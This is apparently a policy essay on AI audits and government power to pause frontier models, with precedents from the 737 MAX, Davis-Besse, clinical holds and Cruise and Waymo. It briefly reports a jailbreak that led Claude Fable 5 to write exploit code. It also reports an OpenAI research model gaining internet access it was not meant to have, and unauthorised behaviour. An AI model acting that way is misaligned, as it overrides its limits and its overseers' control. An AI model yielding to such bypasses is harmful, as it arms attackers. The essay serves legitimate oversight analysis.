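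Outside experts already test some frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, Gadinis reports, and METR spent a month in spring 2026 testing unreleased models from four developers. An audit in the Illinois sense also examines the company, including its records, its controls and whether it kept its promises, and far fewer organisations have experience of that. Four business groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The groups had an interest in saying so, but the absence of agreed standards supports their claim.

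Even so, six companies have promised the Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs this group of officials, and Congress has given it no power to regulate developers.

On 3 December its leaders met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to put dates on the Joint Commitment, the September pact that already included a promise of independent audits. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

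- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

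The deadline is not legally binding. Stan reports that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December with an auditor of its choice. The listed commitments do not specify the auditor's qualifications, what the auditor may see or whether the auditor must publish anything. SAFA, the planned industry body, intends to write qualifications for auditors but has not launched.

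The companies may still take the deadline seriously for fear of further export controls. But officials could then accept a weak audit from a company they favoured.

Anthropic suggested a stronger system in a June 2026 framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. The framework would let evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report. Anthropic also proposed exploring licences for evaluators and paying them from public or pooled funds, so that they don't depend on any one developer. The federal bill that Anthropic drafted later would instead let evaluators certify themselves.

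### Does checking the auditors duplicate their work?

Thomas objects that regulatory markets would need two layers of technical review. If the government sets only an outcome, it cannot tell whether a private auditor's results are valid without developing and running tests of its own. He would rather have an SRO do the audits itself, or keep private auditors but set rules about process, such as which tests a developer must run, because compliance with those rules is easier to verify.

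The Accounting Oversight Board's practice suggests that a supervisor can check auditors without redoing all their work. The Board reads the working papers from a sample of audits. California's grounds for suspending an auditor include conflicts of interest, poor records, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity, and the state can check most of these without testing a model. In Gujarat, a system that made auditors more honest included repeating only some of their pollution readings.

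Retesting only a sample of models deters dishonest auditing less when there are few developers. Suppose the government retests one model in five, and an auditor loses all its clients if a retest shows that it passed a dangerous model. If the auditor has *n* clients paying equal fees, it can expect to lose *n*/5 fees by passing a dangerous model and one fee, from that model's developer, by failing it. An auditor that cares only about money will therefore be honest only if it has more than five clients, and only about five US companies train the most capable models.

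The government could retest more models, but this would bring back the duplication that Thomas objects to. A cheaper solution is to assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, so that an auditor loses no income by failing a model. Retesting a sample would then be enough for most of an audit. But wrongly passing a model that can help someone make a biological weapon could be disastrous, and punishing the auditor afterwards would not undo the harm. Having the government repeat that test on every frontier model would be worth the cost.

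## How regulators in other industries order a halt

Retesting a model is useful only if someone can keep it off the market when it fails. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and cars can refuse to approve a product before sale, suspend its use, or order its maker to recall it. The table gives a US example of each power.

| Power | Example | Legal test | Who decides? | When does it take effect? | How can the firm appeal? |
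|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing approval | New medicines | The company has not shown that the drug is safe and works | FDA | The drug stays off sale until the FDA approves it | FDA hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| Suspending use | Airliners | A safety emergency requires immediate action | Head of the FAA | Immediately | Federal appeals court, within 60 days |
| Ordering a recall | Cars | A safety defect, or a breach of a safety standard | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | After an investigation and a chance for the maker to respond | Federal district court |

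Under pre-market approval, the company has to show that its product should be approved, and it earns nothing from the product until it does. To suspend a product already in use, the regulator has to justify the order, and the product stays in use while the regulator gathers evidence.

A recall is often the weakest kind of halt, because most owners keep driving a recalled car until a dealer repairs it. The traffic safety agency seldom has to order a recall, since carmakers usually agree to one when the agency presses them. For a driverless car, the repair may be only a software update.

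### The 737 MAX grounding

The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, in October 2018. Instead it told pilots how to respond to the fault while Boeing worked on new software. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed. The House transportation committee made the analysis public a year later.

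After the Boeing 737 MAX's second crash, on 10 March 2019, dozens of countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). On 12 March the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that foreign regulators had sent no data that would justify a grounding (FAA, 2021). Newspapers reported that Boeing's chief executive called President Trump the same day to vouch for the aircraft.

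Trump announced the grounding the next afternoon (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*). The FAA said that wreckage from the site and better satellite data had revealed similarities between the crashes. Its formal order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited only "the possibility of a shared cause". The law therefore did not require proof that the crashes had the same cause, and the FAA had waited for more evidence than it needed. Foreign regulators acted on less evidence, though they were not grounding an aircraft built by their own country's industry.

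The order took effect at once. Aircraft in the air could land but not take off again, and airlines could get permits to fly them without passengers for storage, testing or repair. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. The order had no end date, and the FAA repeatedly refused to set one.

The grounding lasted 20 months. In June 2019 the FAA found a further risk that Boeing had to fix. FAA pilots and engineers flew the modified aircraft a year later, and the agency then took public comments on the design changes. It lifted the order on 18 November 2020. Each aircraft still needed the new design and maintenance work before it could carry passengers, and pilots needed new training, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022). Other countries made their own decisions about returning the aircraft to service.

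The FAA acted faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9. The next day it grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. Less than three weeks later it approved an inspection procedure, and each aircraft could fly again once it had passed. This was an easier case because it was obvious which part had failed.

### Davis-Besse

In early 2001 engineers at a South Carolina plant found serious cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. A nozzle that broke off could let the cooling water escape. That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002.

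The NRC had good reason to expect cracks at Davis-Besse. The company that built its reactor had built six others of the same type, and all six had cracked and leaking nozzles. At its latest inspection, FirstEnergy had looked at only 45 of Davis-Besse's 69 nozzles, and it had never examined four of the others.

On 21 November Travers, the NRC's executive director, sent the commissioners a draft shutdown order (*Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, 2001). Its legal test was whether the NRC still had "reasonable assurance" that the public was adequately protected. FirstEnergy could have requested a hearing within 20 days, but the request would not have delayed the shutdown. To suspend the order in the meantime, the company would have had to show that the order rested on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

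The NRC never issued its draft shutdown order. It told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked whether the company could do anything to change the agency's mind. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler and give an operator the job of starting emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), but the agency accepted them within days.

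After the shutdown, workers found the hole that acid had eaten in the reactor's six-inch steel lid. The remaining lining was less than a third of an inch thick, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

The NRC's own risk estimate had not supported the later date. It put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a leak at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor core at 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives the yearly risk of core damage:

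1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500

This was more than five times the NRC's usual limit of 1 in 100,000 for approving a change to a plant's licence. Officials replied that the extra risk would last only seven weeks. But their figure for those weeks, about 1 in 200,000, was ten times the level in the agency's guidance on temporary exceptions. The true risk was higher, because the estimate left out corrosion of the lid.

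GAO also found that NRC officials thought they needed direct proof of a leak to close the plant for breaking its licence, but only an inspection during a shutdown could supply that proof. The draft order avoided this problem by relying on the hazard instead. The agency had no specific guidance on when to close a plant, and it rejected GAO's recommendation to write some.

FirstEnergy had warned that an early shutdown could be costly and cause power shortages, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the company this cost. The NRC's chairman called that finding incorrect in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). The expert staff had agreed unanimously that seven more weeks of operation posed no significant safety concern, and the cracks turned out to be within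 the range they had predicted. GAO could not settle the dispute because the NRC had not documented its reasons.

Meserve was right that nobody at the NRC had known about the hole, so it is unfair to judge the staff as if they had. But an inspection can also find dangers nobody predicted, and the NRC did not account for that possibility in its calculation.

The NRC managed the restart better. On 13 March 2002, a week after the discovery, it confirmed six commitments that FirstEnergy had to meet before restarting the reactor, and it added a detailed checklist in August, according to the NRC's *EA-03-214* (2004). It allowed the restart in March 2004 and required annual independent assessments for five years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy just over $5 million, while the two-year shutdown cost the company about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity.

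### Clinical holds

A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a planned trial of a new drug or suspends one in progress. A company that wants to test a drug on people for the first time has to apply to the FDA, which has 30 days to review the plan. If the FDA does not object, the trial can begin, but the agency can still impose a hold later on all or part of it.

The FDA can put a drug trial on hold if it poses an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" to the participants. It can also do so because information is missing, so it does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. The head of the FDA division that reviews the drug makes the decision, which takes effect immediately, and the company can appeal to more senior officials. During a hold on an ongoing study, researchers cannot enrol new patients and must normally stop giving the drug to existing ones, unless the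 FDA decides that stopping would be less safe.

Holds are fairly common. The FDA's main drug centre receives about 1,500 first applications a year, and in 2013 it put about 9% of them on hold. The FDA can also impose holds with very little evidence of harm. In January 2026 it halted trials of two Regenxbio gene therapies after one participant treated with one of them developed a tumour, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'*.

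Before the FDA lifts a hold, the company has to answer every problem the FDA has listed. The FDA replies within 30 days, so most of the delay is the time the company takes to answer. Holds on cell and gene therapies lasted 6.2 months on average in a study reported by CGTLive (2024). A partial hold can let some of the work continue. In December 2021 the FDA stopped bluebird bio from giving its sickle-cell gene therapy to patients under 18, while the trial continued for adults. The FDA lifted the hold a year later (Pink Sheet, *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*) and approved the treatment in December 2023.

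The FDA can act on weaker evidence than the FAA or the NRC partly because a trial has few participants and no paying customers. But a hold usually lowers the company's share price, and patients who have run out of other treatments may lose their best chance.

### Cruise and Waymo

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy driverless cars on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the cars can carry paying passengers. It can take months to approve a request. Waymo filed one in January 2026, and the commission approved it in August (CPUC, 2026). The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit much faster.

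The DMV first tried a partial halt with Cruise, which General Motors owned. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection but had not pointed out the dragging.

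Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. It never regained its California permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. Halving the fleet had left fewer cars that could cause harm but had not changed how the cars drove.

In 2026, Waymo's cars began driving into freeway construction zones. After incidents in May, the DMV imposed restrictions, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to fix the problem. In November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, and another appeared to try to get past police who were slowing traffic. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026).

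The California DMV banned Waymo from freeways by changing its permit instead of suspending it, so the cars still carry passengers on city streets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collision or injury (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but it also stopped using freeways in every other market.

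New California rules also allow much smaller halts. Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars during an incident, and any cars already inside must leave, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### Can a self-regulatory organisation halt a product?

FINRA can ask one of its hearing panels for a temporary cease-and-desist order in cases such as fraud or misuse of customers' money. It must show that it will probably win the full case and that investors would otherwise suffer significant harm before the case ends. The panel normally holds a hearing within 15 days. The firm can appeal to the SEC, but the order stays in force unless the SEC suspends it. In April 2013 FINRA sought such an order to stop a brokerage, Success Trade Securities, from selling promissory notes to professional athletes.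 FINRA can make a firm stop selling an investment this way, though less quickly than the FAA can ground an aircraft.

Stock exchanges, which are also SROs, can act within seconds. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, the exchanges stop all trading in US shares for 15 minutes. They do so again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. A 7% fall triggered a halt four times in March 2020. The exchanges had set the thresholds in advance with the SEC's approval, so nobody had to decide during the panic whether to stop trading.

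FINRA can also halt trading in shares not listed on an exchange. In December 2022 it stopped trading in one such security, MMTLP, shortly before the issuer was due to cancel the shares, so trading never resumed. Investors sued, but courts generally treat SROs as immune from damages claims over their regulatory decisions. An AI body without that immunity might hesitate to halt a valuable product.

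The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't close a reactor. Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close Peach Bottom, and even if INPO suspended a member, that might not force the member's plant to shut.

None of these private bodies can order a long halt to a product the public uses every day. A short trading halt treats every member alike and protects a market they all depend on. When a regulator grounds one company's airliner, that company bears most of the cost, its rivals may gain sales, and most of the benefit goes to passengers. An SRO run by competitors would face suspicion whichever way it decided, as well as the antitrust and constitutional limits on private power. A long halt also affects many people outside the industry, such as the households that use a reactor's electricity, so a public body has a better claim to decide whether they should bear the burden.

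### Delay, partial halts and restart conditions

| Case | Time from warning to halt | What stopped? | How long? | When did the firm learn the restart conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Over four months from the first crash, three days from the second | All passenger flights | 20 months | As the review went on |
| Davis-Besse | Six months from the NRC's request for inspections | One reactor | Two years | The first six within about a week of the discovery |
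| Gene-therapy trials | Varies | All or part of a trial | 6.2 months on average | Within 30 days of the hold |
| Cruise | 22 days from the accident | All driverless cars in California | Never lifted | At the time of the suspension |
| Waymo | Six months from the first incidents that led to restrictions | Freeway driving | In force in November 2026 | At the time of the ban, in general terms |

Several of these prominent cases are famous because a regulator waited too long. Needless halts attract less attention, so the table can't show that regulators usually act too late. It does show how commercial pressure can cause delay. The FAA and the NRC both had the legal power to act sooner, but the cost of a halt was immediate and certain, while the harm might never happen.

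Deadlines are vulnerable to the same pressure. In the Davis-Besse case, NRC staff had to explain why 31 December mattered more for safety than 1 January and, according to the inspector general, could not. No single day makes much difference, so a regulator that has to defend each one can easily end up granting weeks of extra time. One solution is a rule that automatically stops the product on a set date unless the company has proved that the product is safe. Pre-market approval has much the same effect.

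Partial halts are easier to order because they cost less and preserve more of a product's benefits. A full suspension of Waymo would have removed cars that the company says are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026). But a partial halt works only if its limits match the danger. The freeway ban covers the type of road where the incidents that prompted it happened, whereas halving Cruise's fleet left the same fault in every remaining car. A regulator that does not yet know the cause may have to stop all ordinary use, but it can exempt the work needed to fix the product, as the FAA's grounding order did for test and repair flights.

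If a regulator sets restart conditions early, the company knows what to fix, and it is harder for either side to change the terms under pressure. The NRC's 2001 draft order would have required FirstEnergy to inspect every nozzle and get the agency's approval of the results before restarting. The FAA could not have been as precise in March 2019, because it did not yet know what was wrong with the aircraft. It could still have set the procedure in advance, including who would test a repair, who would review the results and how quickly the agency would respond. The FDA does this for clinical holds. It can't know in advance what evidence will resolve every safety problem, but it will answer within 30 days of receiving a company's complete response to the hold.

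## Whether an AI regulator should be able to order a pause

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market with an order that had no end date and no restart conditions. Congress had never passed a law for halting an AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and is meant for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

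At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

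Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, according to Just Security, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

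Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either was enough. The regulation concerns users from listed countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. Export law also requires a "release" of technology, and someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal framework was at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

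The two sides also disagreed about the danger, which Lutnick's letter did not detail. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique exposed minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

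The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, Tech Policy Press reported. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The head of the department's export bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

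### The pressure on OpenAI

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began a preview with about 20 partners on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected a staggered release, but not that officials would approve each customer.

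OpenAI's own tests had put Sol, the most powerful version, below its threshold for critical cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that Sol found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce one that worked. CAISI, the government's testing centre, then ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July.

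Nobody had formally ordered OpenAI to do anything. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing. But the government had just forced a competitor's models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. In one respect an informal request is worse than an order, because the company has no written decision to challenge.

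### OpenAI's own pauses

In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. There had been a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on 7 August OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

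OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and monitor them more closely. After the most serious alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a research model had gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised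 behaviour.

These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop expensive work without an order. They also covered training, which the Fable order did not. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as a fix and when to resume, and outsiders could not overrule it. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not stop at the same time, though it paused some training later. Four days before OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic had said it would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

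### Legal powers to halt a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It normally has to give the developer at least ten working days to respond first, or less in an emergency. It can accept binding commitments instead of a halt. The Act sets no maximum duration. A developer can challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but it stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

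The three US bills differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so the regulator can halt a model by withholding approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator has to notice the danger and act in time to halt a model.

The SAFE AI Act would create an emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", in the words of Rep. Sara Jacobs. In her November announcement, she promised due process but did not specify a time limit or an appeal procedure. The Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities or resources grow. If a company that normally quadruples its training compute every year were allowed only to double it, the company would need two years to reach the level it would otherwise reach in one. This would give safety researchers more time without stopping development completely. Computing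 power is fairly easy to measure, but developers can also improve their models through better methods, and there is no agreed scale for measuring capability.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal court would decide whether to order a pause. Hashim noted that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case and could not rely only on an outside evaluator's findings.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides? | How long? | Appeal |
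|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June | National security concern about foreign access | Commerce secretary | No fixed limit | Very limited court review |
| EU AI Act | A halt is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| MONITOR Act | The model lacks approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Until approval | Federal court |
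| FRONTIER Act | The government judges a model dangerous | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Not reported | Federal court |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency power | Serious and immediate danger | Commerce secretary | Not reported | Federal court |
| SAFE AI Act, growth limits | Development is moving too fast | CAISI | Ongoing | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | The department persuades a judge that a model is dangerous | Federal court | Set by the court | Higher court |

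The table assumes that the general law letting companies challenge a federal agency's final decisions would apply under the three bills. An ordinary challenge can take months or years, so without a special deadline it would do little to protect a company from a short but wrongful halt.

### The case for a pause power

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for such a power days before Lutnick's letter arrived. According to Rozenshtein, he wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. Anthropic repeated the principle in its statement protesting against the Fable order, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

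Some of the harm would be irreversible. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back weapon instructions the model has already given out or data that hackers have already stolen. Thomas touches on this when he says AI's catastrophic risks need intervention in advance. Fines come too late for such harm, and those in the state laws are small compared with the profit from an early release. A pause order deprives the developer of that profit while the order is in force.

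Competition makes it harder for companies to stop on their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, but agreement looked difficult, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies and countries to coordinate the pace of development. A government could order every developer to stop at once, so companies would not have to risk breaking antitrust law by agreeing to a pause among themselves.

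This argument supports a general order better than an order against one company. When only Fable was offline, Anthropic's customers could move to OpenAI, and OpenAI's only new reason to be careful was fear of the same treatment. To remove the competitive pressure, a regulator would have to apply the same standard to every comparable model.

### The case against, and the replies

Anthropic argued that withdrawing models whenever a narrow bypass is found would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can make its safeguards perfect. That is a good objection to the standard Lutnick seems to have used, but not to halting a model that gives attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere, which Amodei's own proposal would allow.

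A power to order a pause could be misused for political ends. Rozenshtein says Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Fable order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to put the same controls on other models with similar hacking abilities. Even if officials sincerely feared Fable, outsiders had reason to suspect a grudge. But refusing to pass a law would not prevent this kind of abuse, since the government acted without one in June. A new law would help only if it also stopped officials who could not meet its requirements from sending another export letter instead.

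**Lost benefits.** OpenAI objected that government control over access kept the best tools from developers and businesses. Halting a model can also reduce safety. The June order disabled Mythos as well as Fable, and defenders were using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers did. A regulator deciding whether to halt a model therefore has to consider the protection that would be lost.

Sacks warned that restricting American models would endanger the US lead in AI, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). When the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its powerful Kimi K3 model in July, he blamed America for "tying itself in knots", Claims Journal reported. But Fable had been offline for only 18 days and GPT-5.6 had been in restricted preview for only 13, too little time to explain much of Moonshot's progress. His warning would be stronger against long or frequent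 pauses, which could persuade customers that American models were unreliable.

The R Street Institute argues that export controls are hard to enforce on software because they work only where goods pass through a physical chokepoint. This is true of model weights that anyone can copy. But when a model runs only on its developer's servers, those servers are a chokepoint, and Anthropic shut down both of its models within hours.

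The hardest objection to answer is that the evidence may be too uncertain to justify any halt. In June the government and Anthropic looked at the same demonstration and drew opposite conclusions. Waiting for certainty is risky too, as the Boeing and Davis-Besse cases showed. A regulator needs some way to weigh the risk of halting unnecessarily against the risk of waiting too long.

### A decision rule

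Suppose a model already in use may have a serious defect. Let *p* be the chance that the defect exists and *H* the harm it would cause. Let *q* be the share of that harm that a pause would avert, for example by giving the developer time to fix the model. The expected benefit of a pause is then *p* × *H* × *q*. The pause costs *c* a day for *d* days, including the value users lose, whether or not the defect turns out to be real. A pause is worth ordering if:

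p × H × q > c × d

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a defect that would cause $50 billion of harm, and a pause would avert 80% of that harm. The expected benefit of the pause is 0.01 × $50 billion × 0.8, or $400 million. If each day of the pause costs $50 million, it is worthwhile for up to eight days.

All these figures are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to *p*. The next table changes only that number.

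| Chance of a serious defect | Longest worthwhile pause |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 hours |
| 1% | 8 days |
| 2.25% | 18 days |
| 10% | 80 days |

On these figures, a halt as long as Fable's would make sense only if the chance of a serious defect was above 2.25%. Sacks's description of a cyber weapon implies a much higher chance, and Anthropic's account implies one close to zero. Sacks and Anthropic could therefore agree on the rule and still disagree about the order. Independent tests of the Amazon technique might have settled the disagreement, but more argument about the value of innovation would not.

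The Fable dispute was also about *q*. If eight other models could do the same thing, an attacker who lost access to Fable would use one of them. If *q* were only 2%, the eight-day limit would shrink to about five hours. Likewise, a pause averts less harm when a foreign competitor offers an equally dangerous model.

When a regulator is unsure whether a model is defective, a short pause for testing can be worthwhile even if a full pause is not. Suppose a full repair would take 30 days. At $50 million a day, the pause would cost $1.5 billion, far more than the $400 million benefit. But the regulator could halt the model for three days to test it, and extend the pause only if the tests confirmed the defect. The first three days would cost $150 million. The remaining 27 would cost $1.35 billion, but with only a 1% chance of being needed, they add $13.5 million to the expected cost. The total is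 $163.5 million, which is less than the benefit. This assumes that the tests are accurate and quick, so good testers are valuable to the developer as well as to the public.

A pause that ends without a fix may only postpone the harm, so *q* depends on what the developer does with the time. *H* is even harder to estimate. If the possible harm were $1 trillion instead of $50 billion, the eight-day limit would become 160 days. Many people would also reject any calculation that weighed a small chance of mass death against lost sales. They might prefer a fixed ceiling on the risk, as regulators use for reactors.

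### What a pause cannot reach

When OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in 2025, Altman said the company could not take the weights back after release, according to Analytics Insight. A regulator could order cloud companies to stop hosting such a model, but people could keep running their own copies. For open-weight models, the power to order a pause is therefore useful mainly before release, which favours pre-market approval or a mandatory waiting period over an emergency order.

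**Internal use.** OpenAI said in its August announcement that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Its pauses applied to models in its own research systems, including some that no customer had ever used. An order to stop sales would have left those models running. The Fable order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models, but US citizens at the company could still use them. Thomas's plan and the SAFE AI Act would both require tests before internal use. To enforce a halt inside a company, a regulator would need access to its computing records, because the public can't see whether a training run has stopped.

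The United States can keep foreign users away from an American model, but it can't make a Chinese developer stop training. It could stop American cloud companies from offering the developer's model, as Thomas proposes for closed-weight models that have not passed the SRO's tests. This would do more to protect the US market than to protect Americans from attack, since a foreign hacker could still use the model from abroad. Only an agreement between governments could prevent that.

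### Safeguards against misuse

The June order is a useful test of possible safeguards because it had almost none.

| Safeguard | What happened in June | What a statute could require | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | The order lasted until further notice | Expiry after a week or so unless renewed | A real defect may take longer to fix |
| Stated evidence | The letter gave no details | Written findings, with secret parts shown to cleared staff | Publishing a bypass may help attackers |
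| Fast appeal | Court review was very limited | A decision within days | Judges need technical help |
| Partial restriction | Both models went offline for everyone | The narrowest effective limit | Attackers may find a way round it |

A short expiry does the most to limit the damage from a mistaken order. An official who wants to extend the pause has to produce new evidence, whereas under the Fable order Anthropic had to persuade the government to change its mind. The two-stage calculation above supports this design, because most of the saving comes from ending the pause when the tests find nothing. But a confirmed danger should not return to the market just because the order expires. The regulator could extend the pause beyond the first period by showing that the defect was real and that the developer had not fixed it.

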